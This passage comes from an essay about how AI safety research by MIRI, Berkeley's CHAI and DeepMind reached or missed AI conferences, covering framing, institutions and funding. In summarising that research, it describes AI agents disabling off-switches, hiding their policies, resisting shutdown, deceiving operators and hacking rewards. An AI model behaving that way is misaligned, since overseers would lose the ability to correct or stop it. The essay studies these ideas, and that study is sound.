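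A faster computer would not solve the other problem, which is that nobody can know in general how long to wait for a good answer. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is impossible, because the program could then be used to decide whether any statement is provable:

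1. Search for a proof of φ. If one turns up, answer "provable".
2. Meanwhile, look for a margin ε and a day later than the calculated one on which the price is 1 − ε or less. This could not happen if φ were a theorem, so if it does, answer "not provable".
3. One of the two searches must succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles somewhere below 1.

No program can decide provability in this way for theories as strong as ordinary arithmetic. A program can therefore compute each day's prices but only approach the final ones, and there is no general way to tell how close it has come.

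Garrabrant and colleagues never intended anyone to run the algorithm. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which is not computable, but whose basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They also suggest that economists and game theorists could use logical inductors in models that now assume people see every logical consequence of their beliefs. Soares says more bluntly that machine learning researchers are "not supposed to" use theories like this one.

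### Computable, practical and tested

Being *computable* is a weak requirement because it puts no limit on how long the program takes. A method is *practical* if a program could produce the answer soon enough to be useful, and *experimentally tested* if someone has tried it and measured the results. Papers from all three groups show that a method can have some of these properties without the others.

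| Paper | Outlet | Computable | Practical | Experimentally tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | NIPS 2016 | Yes, to any accuracy | Exactly, for tiny games; approximately, for small grids | Yes, in simulation |
| *Agent Incentives* | AAAI 2021 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *How RL Agents Behave when their Actions are Modified* | AAAI 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in grid worlds |
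| *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* | UAI 2016 | Only in the limit | No | No |
| *Logical Induction* | Preprint 2016 | Yes, for each day's prices | No | No |

The two AAAI papers are useful to compare because they share a method, two authors and a year of publication. *How RL Agents Behave when their Actions are Modified*, by Langlois and Everitt, examines what learning agents do when a user can interrupt or override them. Black-box optimisation, which judges a whole policy by its results, gives an agent an incentive both to hide its policy and to disable the off-switch. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the agent will be free to choose its next action, creates neither incentive. One version of SARSA, a related algorithm, leads the agent to disable the switch but not to hide its policy. Langlois and Everitt derived these results from causal diagrams and then, as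 Everitt and colleagues report, confirmed them in simple grid worlds.

*Agent Incentives* got into the same conference with only theorems and two worked examples, so an experiment was not necessary for acceptance. An experiment might still have improved a paper's chances, and the accepted papers don't show how many purely theoretical ones the reviewers rejected.

Computability was not necessary for publication at an AI conference either, as the grain-of-truth paper shows. *Logical Induction* gives a computable algorithm but was not published at one, though the publication record doesn't show whether it was ever submitted. Its length may also have been an obstacle. The full paper runs to more than 120 pages, and the short version omits every proof for lack of space. The CIRL paper and *Agent Incentives* also moved proofs into supplements, but far fewer of them.

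### Whether it had to be machine learning

Influence diagrams came from decision analysis, and much of the work that *Agent Incentives* builds on appeared in journals such as *Operations Research* and *Management Science*. AI researchers had adopted the diagrams by the 1990s, when papers about them appeared at UAI and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. So the paper drew on a subject that had been familiar at AI conferences for decades. It did not propose a new way for machines to learn, and AAAI put it in a track on philosophy and ethics.

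*The Off-Switch Game* has no learning algorithm either, and its main result is close to an old one about the value of information. It appeared at IJCAI, which covers all of AI. The CIRL paper, which is much closer to machine learning, appeared at NIPS. Closeness to machine learning may therefore have affected which conference accepted a paper more than whether any conference accepted it, although three papers are weak evidence.

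Reviewers may also be more willing to forgive a familiar method's weaknesses because they already know them. Everitt and colleagues concede that their analysis requires knowing the causal graph, which is a serious limitation, but they can fairly reply that causal models in general require the same. Garrabrant and colleagues had an algorithm that nobody could run, and they could not point to an established field that accepted the same limitation.

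## The view that describing safety as a machine learning problem made the difference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a far more capable system that people ask for a way to cure Parkinson's disease. It plans to build so many robotic laboratories that they would damage the biosphere. Both systems go wrong because their objective covers one thing people want and leaves out everything else they care about.

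On this view, the Berkeley and causal incentives papers got into AI conferences and MIRI's mostly did not because the groups described much the same worry differently. MIRI described it as a danger of superintelligence, while the other two described it as a fault in the kind of system that reviewers already build. A reviewer at a machine learning conference might see a system that breaks a vase as an engineering fault and one that damages the biosphere as science fiction.

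### How the papers begin

MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), brings up superintelligence in its third sentence. Soares and Fallenstein argue in the next paragraph that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligent system would have an incentive to take the resources that people are using. They conclude that "most goals would put the agent at odds with human interests", and that the agent would have reason to deceive its operators and resist debugging. The first example of a real program comes on the third page. Researchers used a genetic algorithm to make an oscillator, and it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein mention this mainly to say that a superintelligence would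 make it "look trite".

The CIRL paper begins more gently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a system needs to align its values with people's if it is "to be helpful to humans and to pose no unwarranted risks". They call this "value alignment" and illustrate it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Superintelligence comes up only through a citation of Nick Bostrom, in a sentence that mentions both the "long-term implications for the future of AI" and the "short-term utility" of the work. The next sentence is about self-driving cars and personal assistants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that economists have long studied a similar problem between employers and employees, and cite a 1975 article called "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

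The paper still includes the alarming version of the worry, opening with Norbert Wiener's warning about "a mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", meaning a machine that nobody can stop. Readers who find this far-fetched can skip it and still want a robot that makes coffee the way they like it.

*Agent Incentives* goes further in this direction. Everitt and colleagues ask how to choose an objective that will "induce safe and fair behaviour", and their two main examples are a university that might discriminate between applicants and a recommender that might polarise its users. Both were familiar controversies by 2021. The paper mentions the shutdown button only once, in passing. Two years earlier, Everitt and three colleagues at DeepMind had used the same kind of diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, whose title refers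 to artificial general intelligence (AGI). But they presented that paper at a workshop on AI safety, where the term was uncontroversial. The difference suggests that researchers at least suited their wording to their audience.

*The Off-Switch Game* doesn't fit this pattern. IJCAI accepted it for the main programme, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in the abstract that many rational agents would have strong incentives to preserve themselves. They then quote Alan Turing's 1951 remark that machines might come to think more intelligently than people do. They also cite Steve Omohundro's 2008 work on the subgoals a machine would pursue whatever its final goal, as MIRI's agenda does, and suggest that the game's two players could stand for "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems".

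*Safely Interruptible Agents* had similarly appeared at UAI in 2016. Krakovna describes it as formalising what it means to give an agent an incentive to obey shutdown signals. Reviewers were evidently willing to accept papers about machines that resist being switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* may have been easier to publish because a sceptic could review it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the danger as disputed, and cite people who think an AI would resist shutdown only if someone programmed it to. They say the debate has relied on informal arguments, and replace these with a game in which the robot has three options. A reviewer can check the theorem about that game without deciding whether superintelligence is likely.

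### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

The best-known deliberate attempt to redescribe AI safety is a paper by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by a wrong objective, a careless training process or some other error in building the system. They chose this focus because they thought talk of superintelligent agents "can lead to unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that it is usually more productive to discuss practical problems with modern machine learning. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

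"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (negative side effects), or cover a mess with something it can't see through (reward hacking). It has to judge what is rubbish without constantly asking people whether they have lost anything (scalable oversight). It should not try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift). Olah admitted that these were "minor issues today" but thought they would matter for future systems.

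The change went beyond vocabulary. Take side effects, which earlier writers had discussed informally under the name of "low impact agents". Amodei and colleagues start with the obvious remedy, a penalty for the difference between the present state of the world and the initial one:

penalty = d(sₜ, s₀)

A robot penalized whenever its surroundings change would resist every change, including those that people make. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore suggests comparing the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

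Another idea is to penalise an agent for having influence, using an existing measure called empowerment, which is the amount of information the agent's actions could transmit to its future surroundings. This fails too, because a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit. The penalty could even lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later.

None of these difficulties requires a superintelligence, and a student could test the proposals in a small simulated world. Amodei and colleagues suggest experiments for each problem. OpenAI wrote in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that researchers were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, a set of standard test environments.

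The new terms caught on quickly. By December 2016, Krakovna was using "safe exploration" as a heading in her list of safety papers from NIPS and describing another paper as work on scalable oversight. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which appeared at NeurIPS the same year. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list that Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016, along with their cleaning robot example.

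This is the best evidence for the framing view, because a problem that people had discussed informally became a subject for the main conferences after researchers described it differently. But the new description came with suggested experiments and references to existing methods, so it's hard to say how much the wording contributed. And *Concrete Problems* was a preprint, as Google's page for the paper by Amodei and colleagues confirms, so it became influential without having to persuade any conference reviewers.

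### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI tried something similar at almost the same time. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half of its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on a new agenda about what to do if techniques like those used in machine learning at the time led to AGI. The agenda appealed to MIRI partly because it had "more obvious connections to the leading paradigms in AI and ML" than its recent work on logical uncertainty, and so would make collaboration easier.

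The agenda listed eight problems, with everyday examples. A system that has seen a hundred burritos should make more burritos, not tiny objects that are easier to make and technically count as burritos. A system told to put a strawberry in a room should not just trick its own sensors into detecting one.

One of the eight problems, *inductive ambiguity identification*, shows how far the agenda moved towards ordinary machine learning. Taylor and colleagues retell a story, perhaps apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the American ones from a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognise brightness. A better system would detect that both tank type and brightness fit the labels, and would ask a person to label a picture of an American tank in the sun. The answer would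 rule out brightness. Researchers in *active learning* already studied systems that ask questions in this way.

Existing methods usually assumed either a very simple set of possible rules or new examples that resemble the training data. The second assumption fails if the Soviets respond to a tank-recognition network by disguising their tanks. Taylor and colleagues also wanted guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, so a method that was right 95% of the time would not be enough.

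*Concrete Problems* includes almost the same problem under the name of distributional shift, and Taylor and colleagues say "the underlying technical challenge is the same". But *Concrete Problems* suggests training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and checking whether it correctly signals its uncertainty about noisy or accented speech. Systems at the time were usually overconfident, so anyone who reduced the overconfidence would have a result to report. It is much less clear what would count as partial success if the standard is zero significant mistakes.

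The aim had not changed much either. In their 2016 slides *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues give their goal as knowing "how to train smarter-than-human AI systems to perform large, useful tasks".

MIRI published little from the new agenda. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 but did not examine this part thoroughly because so little of it existed. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI rated its progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). It had expected a 3 in both error tolerance and value specification, the areas that covered most of the new agenda, but gave itself a 1 and a 2 respectively. It gave a 5 to logical uncertainty and related work, which belonged to the old agenda. For 2017, it predicted a 1 in both of the newer areas.

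Carey's conference paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* probably owes something to the agenda, since he had been working on it when MIRI hired him in the summer of 2016 (MIRI 2016). The agenda's eighth problem was how to avoid giving systems incentives to manipulate their operators or compete for resources, which is close to what Carey later studied with the causal incentives group.

This episode provides little evidence of how reviewers would have treated MIRI's research if MIRI had described more of it in the language of machine learning. The agenda seems to have produced few papers to submit, and MIRI planned to do more of its work in private in 2017 than it had before.

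### MIRI's reputation

In its account of a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways". It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on AI risk "for fear of being associated with MIRI and its ideas".

This is a serious charge from an organisation that was funding MIRI and credited it with describing the alignment problem early and in detail. MIRI's staff also read the page before publication. But the page mainly gives the opinions of three Open Philanthropy staff members, and it names no researcher whom MIRI had put off. Its four technical advisers (Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt) all co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so they already had a stake in describing the subject differently.

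The remark is also about whether researchers would take up the problem, which differs somewhat from whether reviewers would accept a paper on it. *The Off-Switch Game* discusses MIRI's *Corrigibility* on its second page and was still accepted at IJCAI. If the association did harm, it may have mainly harmed MIRI's own papers, and softer wording in any one of them might not have helped much.

### Changing the words or changing the problem

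In 2016 MIRI changed the title of its original agenda from *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI explained in *New paper* (2016) that the change was meant to clarify how this agenda resembled and differed from the new one. The retitled text still begins with superintelligence, and its research problems are the ones MIRI had been working on since 2014.

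The table simplifies the same post's chart of how the three agendas overlap. It adds a corrigibility row from Taylor and colleagues and leaves out topics that appear in only one of the two newer agendas.

| MIRI's 2014 agenda | MIRI's machine learning agenda | *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Generalizable environmental goals | Reward hacking |
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Distributional shift |
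| Domesticity (having little impact) | Impact measures | Negative side effects |
| Corrigibility | Averting instrumental incentives | Mentioned only in passing |
| None | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| Decision theory | None | None |
| Logical uncertainty | None | None |
| Vingean reflection | None | None |

The matches are rough, but the last three rows matter most. Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection made up most of MIRI's work on highly reliable agents, and neither of the newer agendas has a counterpart to them. An author could rewrite the introduction to the CIRL paper around superintelligence, or the one to *The Off-Switch Game* around a vacuum cleaner, without changing any theorem. It would be much harder to present the problem of an agent reasoning about proofs of its own actions as a fault in a speech recogniser.

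MIRI had chosen such problems on purpose. Soares and Fallenstein wanted "uncrowded" topics that ordinary AI research might never solve. They considered program verification crucial but left it out, mainly because an active community was already studying it. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, started with the long-term problems that were easiest to connect to existing research. In *Ask MIRI Anything AMA*, an online question session, a MIRI researcher said the institute typically asks "if we had capability X, how would we achieve outcome Y?" rather than how to build a practical system. In August 2016, MIRI called its chosen problems the ones "least concordant with academic and industry incentives".

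*Logical Induction* also counts against the view that wording made the difference. Its subject, uncertainty about mathematical statements, is not alarming, yet the full paper stayed a preprint. *The Off-Switch Game* begins with machines that don't want to die and was accepted. If frightening language were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite. Wording probably affected how willing people were to start reading, but the choice of problem seems to have mattered more.

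### Whether the taboo has weakened

Researchers could write more openly about these dangers in later years. *Human Control*, published at UAI in 2023, discusses manipulation and shutdown frankly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that by 2025 some people at a large AI company were willing to do work associated with MIRI's theory.

That is too little evidence to show how conference reviewers in 2025 and 2026 react to the word "superintelligence". The clearest main-track example here is still from 2023. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper about machines resisting shutdown, had already appeared at IJCAI in 2017.

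## The view that professors, laboratories and funding made the difference

Three Berkeley professors, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, wrote *The Off-Switch Game* with their doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. MIRI's paper on the same problem, *Corrigibility*, had three authors from the small non-profit and one from Oxford.

On this view, professors, laboratories and funding mattered more than the mathematics or the wording of the papers. Professors who have published for years know what conference reviewers expect of a paper. Their students need publications to start a career, and a well-known university or laboratory can make an odd subject look respectable. Grants pay for more people to do the work.

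### What the professors brought

The same four people wrote the CIRL paper, and five of its 26 references are to earlier work by the three professors. Russell had helped found IRL. Abbeel and Andrew Ng had written a well-known paper on apprenticeship learning in 2004, and Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that people can tell what it is trying to do.

The paper drew on all of this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take from Abbeel and Ng the result that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies are worth the same if they collect the same expected total of each feature. For example, if the weights are θ₁ and θ₂, a path that collects 3 units of the first feature and 5 of the second is worth 3θ₁ + 5θ₂, whatever route it takes. The simulated teacher in their navigation experiment therefore tried to show the robot the right totals. They also describe their teaching method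 as analogous to Dragan's work on motion, except that in their method the human makes her intentions clear to the robot.

Experienced authors also know which arguments to leave out. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL was partly motivated by a concern about how much people can ever tell a machine about what they want. Nobody can specify a system's behaviour completely, because that would require considering everything the system might encounter. A system should therefore limit how quickly it changes the world when it has little information about people's goals. Hadfield-Menell called this "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015", and the argument does not appear in the published paper. However, he was looking back after several years and did not say who had decided to leave it out.

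Some of MIRI's critics thought that it lacked this sort of guidance. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers how much output a selection of MIRI's recent work represented. It summarized their answer as what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought that a supervised student would be substantially more productive, though this was a judgement about productivity, not conference acceptance.

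Russell's textbook may have helped too. *The Off-Switch Game* presents a robot that is uncertain about its goal as a generalisation of the "classical AI paradigm of rational agents", and cites the textbook for that paradigm. A reviewer who had learned AI from the book could read the paper as a change to a familiar model. MIRI had no equivalent. Soares said in 2016 that some alignment research took several university courses' worth of study to understand, and that no textbooks or curricula taught it.

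### Students and employees

During his doctorate, Hadfield-Menell worked on motion planning for robots before writing the papers on assistance games that supplied much of the material for his thesis. In June 2021, CHAI's *Two New AXRP Episodes* introduced him as a former student and current MIT professor. A student who wants a job like that has a strong reason to turn an idea into a conference paper, even if a blog post would reach the people who care most about it.

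A university group also has new students to extend its earlier work. Smitha Milli and Hadfield-Menell extended the off-switch game to many rounds, in which a person repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take. A robot that weighed her orders against its own estimate of her preferences did better than one that always obeyed, unless its designers had left out features of the world that she cared about. If enough features were missing, it could disobey her in the first round and remain confidently wrong. Lawrence Chan was first author of a paper on a different extension, in which the human must learn what she likes by trying things. Both extensions were manageable projects that started from a published model.

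MIRI's employees had no degree to finish, which MIRI saw as an advantage. One staff member argued in 2016 that a non-profit outside universities and industry could pursue work that neither profit nor "publish or perish" would reward, and that if MIRI recreated the pressure to publish, it would be better off at a university. The staff member also said that MIRI still planned to publish more in venues like UAI. So MIRI did not object to conference papers, but its researchers, unlike doctoral students, could do without them.

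If students made the difference, that didn't require much money. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $1 million over five years on the four doctoral students in the 2021 class of its AI fellowship, or about $50,000 a year each. It chose them from 397 applicants. The US National Science Foundation funded Hadfield-Menell's fellowship.

### DeepMind and Oxford

The causal incentives group included researchers from a company laboratory and from universities. *Agent Incentives* had three authors from DeepMind (Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders), along with Ryan Carey from Oxford and Eric Langlois from Toronto. Soon after the group formed, the Future of Humanity Institute announced four papers in "major AI conferences and journals". Everitt was an author of all four. His co-authors on *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, which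 appeared at a leading conference on multi-agent systems, included the Oxford professors Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge.

Supporters of the institutional view would add that laboratories like DeepMind reward their staff for papers, because papers attract other researchers. This is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from the list of publications what DeepMind asked of Everitt or whether he would have published less elsewhere. The company's name also wasn't enough to get every paper into a main track, since his 2019 paper on AGI safety frameworks appeared at a workshop.

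### Reputation and anonymous review

NeurIPS, AAAI and UAI normally hide authors' names from reviewers, which makes it harder to attribute acceptance to a famous name alone. If the system works, a reviewer cannot favour a paper because Russell wrote it or reject one because it came from MIRI. But reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. The CIRL paper was online from June 2016, six months before the conference, and its references suggest that it came from Berkeley.

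Reputation could also gradually change what the field considers a reasonable subject. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that concerns about existential risk were little known among AI researchers in 2015 and something of a taboo. Russell had been giving talks about them, and the question of why people couldn't just switch a machine off kept coming up. The Berkeley group thought their point about incentives was clear, but it was not getting across, so they wrote *The Off-Switch Game* partly to prove it with simple mathematics.

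Hadfield-Menell thinks the paper convinced few of its opponents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered it with a long blog post, and others turned to different concerns. But Hadfield-Menell also thinks that papers like it helped make the subject less taboo. Because of Russell's standing, the group at least had an audience to argue with.

### What the grants show

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, supported both MIRI and CHAI in August 2016. It gave CHAI $5,555,550 to help establish AI safety as an academic field. Open Philanthropy believed that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject and would make it a recognised part of AI and machine learning. It also wanted to support Russell himself, because it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on the risks from AI and thought he had a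 good reputation throughout the field.

Besides Abbeel and Dragan, the centre's co-investigators and collaborators were Tom Griffiths, a psychologist at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Open Philanthropy put a 50% chance on the centre, after two years, both spending at least $2 million a year and having a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

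Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It still gave the smaller sum, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and because MIRI's work was less likely than most to attract traditional funding. One of its concerns was that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and, apart from Jessica Taylor, very little practical experience of machine learning.

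These amounts seem to support the institutional view, but later grants complicate it.

| Award | Recipient | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 | 5 years | Launch of the centre |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | General support |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | General support |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | 2 years | General support |
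| November 2019 | CHAI | $200,000 | 2 years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | 2 years | General support |
| January 2021 | CHAI | $11,955,246 | 5 years | Research and student training |

The 2019 figure for MIRI includes money Open Philanthropy added that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The last figure for CHAI is the total after Open Philanthropy's April 2024 update.

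By the end of 2020, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $14.6 million for MIRI and $5.8 million in direct grants to CHAI. It also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate non-profit. One grant of $705,000 included a year's funding for machine learning researchers BERI had hired, and another of $1,126,160 was mainly for a computing cluster. With these two grants, but not counting two earlier ones to BERI, CHAI's total was about $7.6 million, about half of MIRI's.

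MIRI was not especially poor in 2016 either. It had spent $1.65 million in 2015, and Russell estimated that his centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to provide $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, close to the $7 million that Russell had thought his centre might eventually spend. By then MIRI had a policy of keeping most of its results private, so it was publishing less while its income was rising.

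The comparison leaves out much of Berkeley's funding. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Universities also pay professors' salaries, whereas MIRI had to pay its researchers out of donations. Still, lack of money is a poor explanation for why MIRI published few conference papers.

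Open Philanthropy's grant also came too late to explain CIRL, which was online two months earlier. The published version's acknowledgments list CHAI along with DARPA and several other funders. Russell's reputation was one of the reasons for the grant, so the grant can hardly explain his reputation. How the money was used may matter more than the amount. CHAI's later grants were partly for training students, while MIRI planned to spend its 2017 grant mostly on salaries for researchers, engineers and support staff.

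Reputation and funding did affect each other in MIRI's case. In 2016 Open Philanthropy worried that a large grant might look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It was less worried in 2017 because it had since made more grants in the area. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a highly regarded machine learning researcher. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget, although it was still sceptical of the research after weighing its advisers' views.

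### How shutdown moved from MIRI to Berkeley

The best evidence for the institutional view is that some of MIRI's subjects reached the main conferences after Berkeley took them up. Corrigibility is the clearest example. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a workshop paper from MIRI, by Soares and colleagues, had inspired *The Off-Switch Game*, a main-conference paper from Berkeley. He said the Berkeley group wanted to translate some of the workshop paper's ideas into an assistance game.

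The same claim is weaker for value specification, the problem of giving a machine the right goal. Open Philanthropy credits MIRI with writing about it publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when few others did. But Russell had long worked on inferring goals from behaviour, and the CIRL paper cites no work by MIRI. MIRI may have influenced the paper indirectly, for example through Nick Bostrom's book, which it cites, but the Berkeley researchers could also have reached the problem through Russell's earlier work.

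Ideas also went the other way when Hadfield-Menell gave a talk at MIRI about using CIRL for corrigibility. People there welcomed it as real progress, then looked for cases where it would fail. In one, a person cannot solve a mathematical puzzle without a hint. A robot that assumes she is acting optimally sees her give up and concludes that she never wanted to solve it. If giving hints has any downside, the robot will never offer one. The participants posted their objections on a forum, whereas at Berkeley an objection like this might well have become a student's next paper.

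### Sponsorship or an easier problem

The history of corrigibility fits two explanations equally well. MIRI's work may have needed well-placed academic sponsors, or Berkeley researchers may have chosen the part of MIRI's agenda that was easiest to turn into a paper. Shutdown can be modelled with a few actions and ordinary utilities. Nobody at Berkeley wrote a comparable paper about logical uncertainty or agents that reason about their own proofs.

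The two papers on shutdown differ in too many ways to settle whether professors, laboratories and funding made the difference. *The Off-Switch Game* drops most of the conditions that *Corrigibility* set and adds a human whose choices carry information. MIRI had wanted a general solution, while the Berkeley group was willing to publish one for a much simpler case. Choosing the simpler case made the problem more tractable, but students also learn from their supervisors how to cut a problem down to a publishable size.

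Comparing similar papers under different sponsors would help test this view. If sponsorship was decisive, an established professor should have been able to get one of MIRI's harder subjects into a main conference, and MIRI should have struggled to publish an easy one there on its own. If the subject was decisive, changing the authors should have made little difference. The grain-of-truth paper gives some support to sponsorship, since its first author was at the Australian National University and UAI accepted it even though no computer could use its result.

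Submission records would be better evidence than any list of accepted papers. If conferences repeatedly rejected MIRI's papers on tractable problems while accepting similar papers from Berkeley, that would favour the institutional view, especially if the reviewers could see who wrote them. If MIRI hardly ever submitted such papers, the difference would have more to do with what its researchers wanted to do.

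## The view that MIRI chose not to publish

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. On this view, that policy almost entirely explains why most of MIRI's agent theory wasn't published at AI conferences. But the policy covered only the last three of the seven years from 2015 to 2021, so the view depends on how much MIRI wanted to publish before then.

### The turn to mathematics

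Until 2013, MIRI put much of its effort into public outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. That spring it decided to concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for AI with humane values. One of the reasons MIRI (2013) gave was how academics would receive the work. Research on strategy rested on assumptions about AI that many academics did not share, but any mathematician with the right background could understand a clearly stated problem and might work on it without caring about AI risk. MIRI had recently posted a draft of a mathematical result on its blog, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours.

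In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of MIRI's staff gave two other reasons: nobody else was going to start on the technical work, and some insights about strategy would come only from doing it.

MIRI was willing to submit work for peer review. Its series of posts *2013 in Review* (2014) lists four papers meant for journals, two of them already published, and four chapters in a peer-reviewed Springer book. But these were about strategy or explained earlier ideas. The mathematics came out in technical reports instead. According to the instalment on Friendly AI research, MIRI held five workshops for 35 researchers in 2013, and the last produced seven technical reports.

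Writing took up a lot of researchers' time. One paper, on how an agent could trust the successors it builds, took about two months. MIRI wanted its few researchers to spend their hours on research, so it tried a less time-consuming method, in which Yudkowsky put his rough ideas in a Facebook group and other people turned them into posts for the discussion site LessWrong.

In the same review, MIRI claimed that its work did not have to look alien to academics. It had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, and thought researchers could present their results as ordinary logic, economics or computer science "if they choose to do so". This is good evidence that MIRI saw publication as a choice. But it also had a reason not to push for this. In its experience, people who treated the problems purely as mathematics could work all day on something close to what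 MIRI cared about and produce nothing it could use.

### Ten papers in fifteen months

By 2014, some AI researchers had heard enough about the risks to ask what their students could do about them. In reply, MIRI (2014) promised an overview of its technical agenda. Its main goals for the next year were to do more research, hire more researchers and raise money. It would put recruiting ahead of building an academic field where the two conflicted. It was also talking to UC Berkeley about ways for researchers to work with MIRI from inside the university, two years before CHAI opened there.

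By its own count, MIRI put out ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. That is a respectable rate for a small group, but few of its papers from this period went to the main AI conferences. Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility* at a workshop at AAAI. A shortened version of *Reflective Oracles* appeared in the proceedings of LORI 2015, a conference on logic and rationality. MIRI also had two papers accepted for a 2016 AAAI workshop on ethics, one about goals that most agents would share and one about "quantilizers", which pursue a goal only to a limited degree.

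Leike and colleagues published the grain-of-truth paper at UAI in 2016. It was one of several recent papers that MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy to consider for review, and a MIRI staff member said later that year that it was the only one of them written with publication and academic outreach in mind. So the one paper in the group that was meant for publication was accepted at a conference, though its first author worked at a university.

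When MIRI reviewed its 2015 work in *2015 in Review* (July 2016), some of that year's results had only just come out and others were still unpublished. That autumn, it wrote in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* that its public output "lags behind our private research" on how AI might still turn out well in pessimistic scenarios, such as one with little time left before AGI. It named technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks and asked people skilled at it to get in touch.

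### What came of the plans of 2016

In late 2016, MIRI's staff said they were submitting *Logical Induction* to journals and "definitely" planned to publish more at conferences like UAI. But the full version of *Logical Induction* was still a preprint when Garrabrant and colleagues last revised it, in December 2020. The public record doesn't show whether journals rejected it or the authors gave up. MIRI's bibliography has no UAI paper from 2017 to 2021.

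Some results did reach journals, but slowly. By March 2016 Andrew Critch had written a paper extending Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019, and MIRI announced it as a "belated" item in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Vanessa Kosoy's "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" was MIRI's other main work on logical uncertainty in 2016, according to *2016 in Review* (2017). A staff member called it useful research that would do little for relations with academics, and thought MIRI might later revise it for publication. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020.

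### The policy of November 2018

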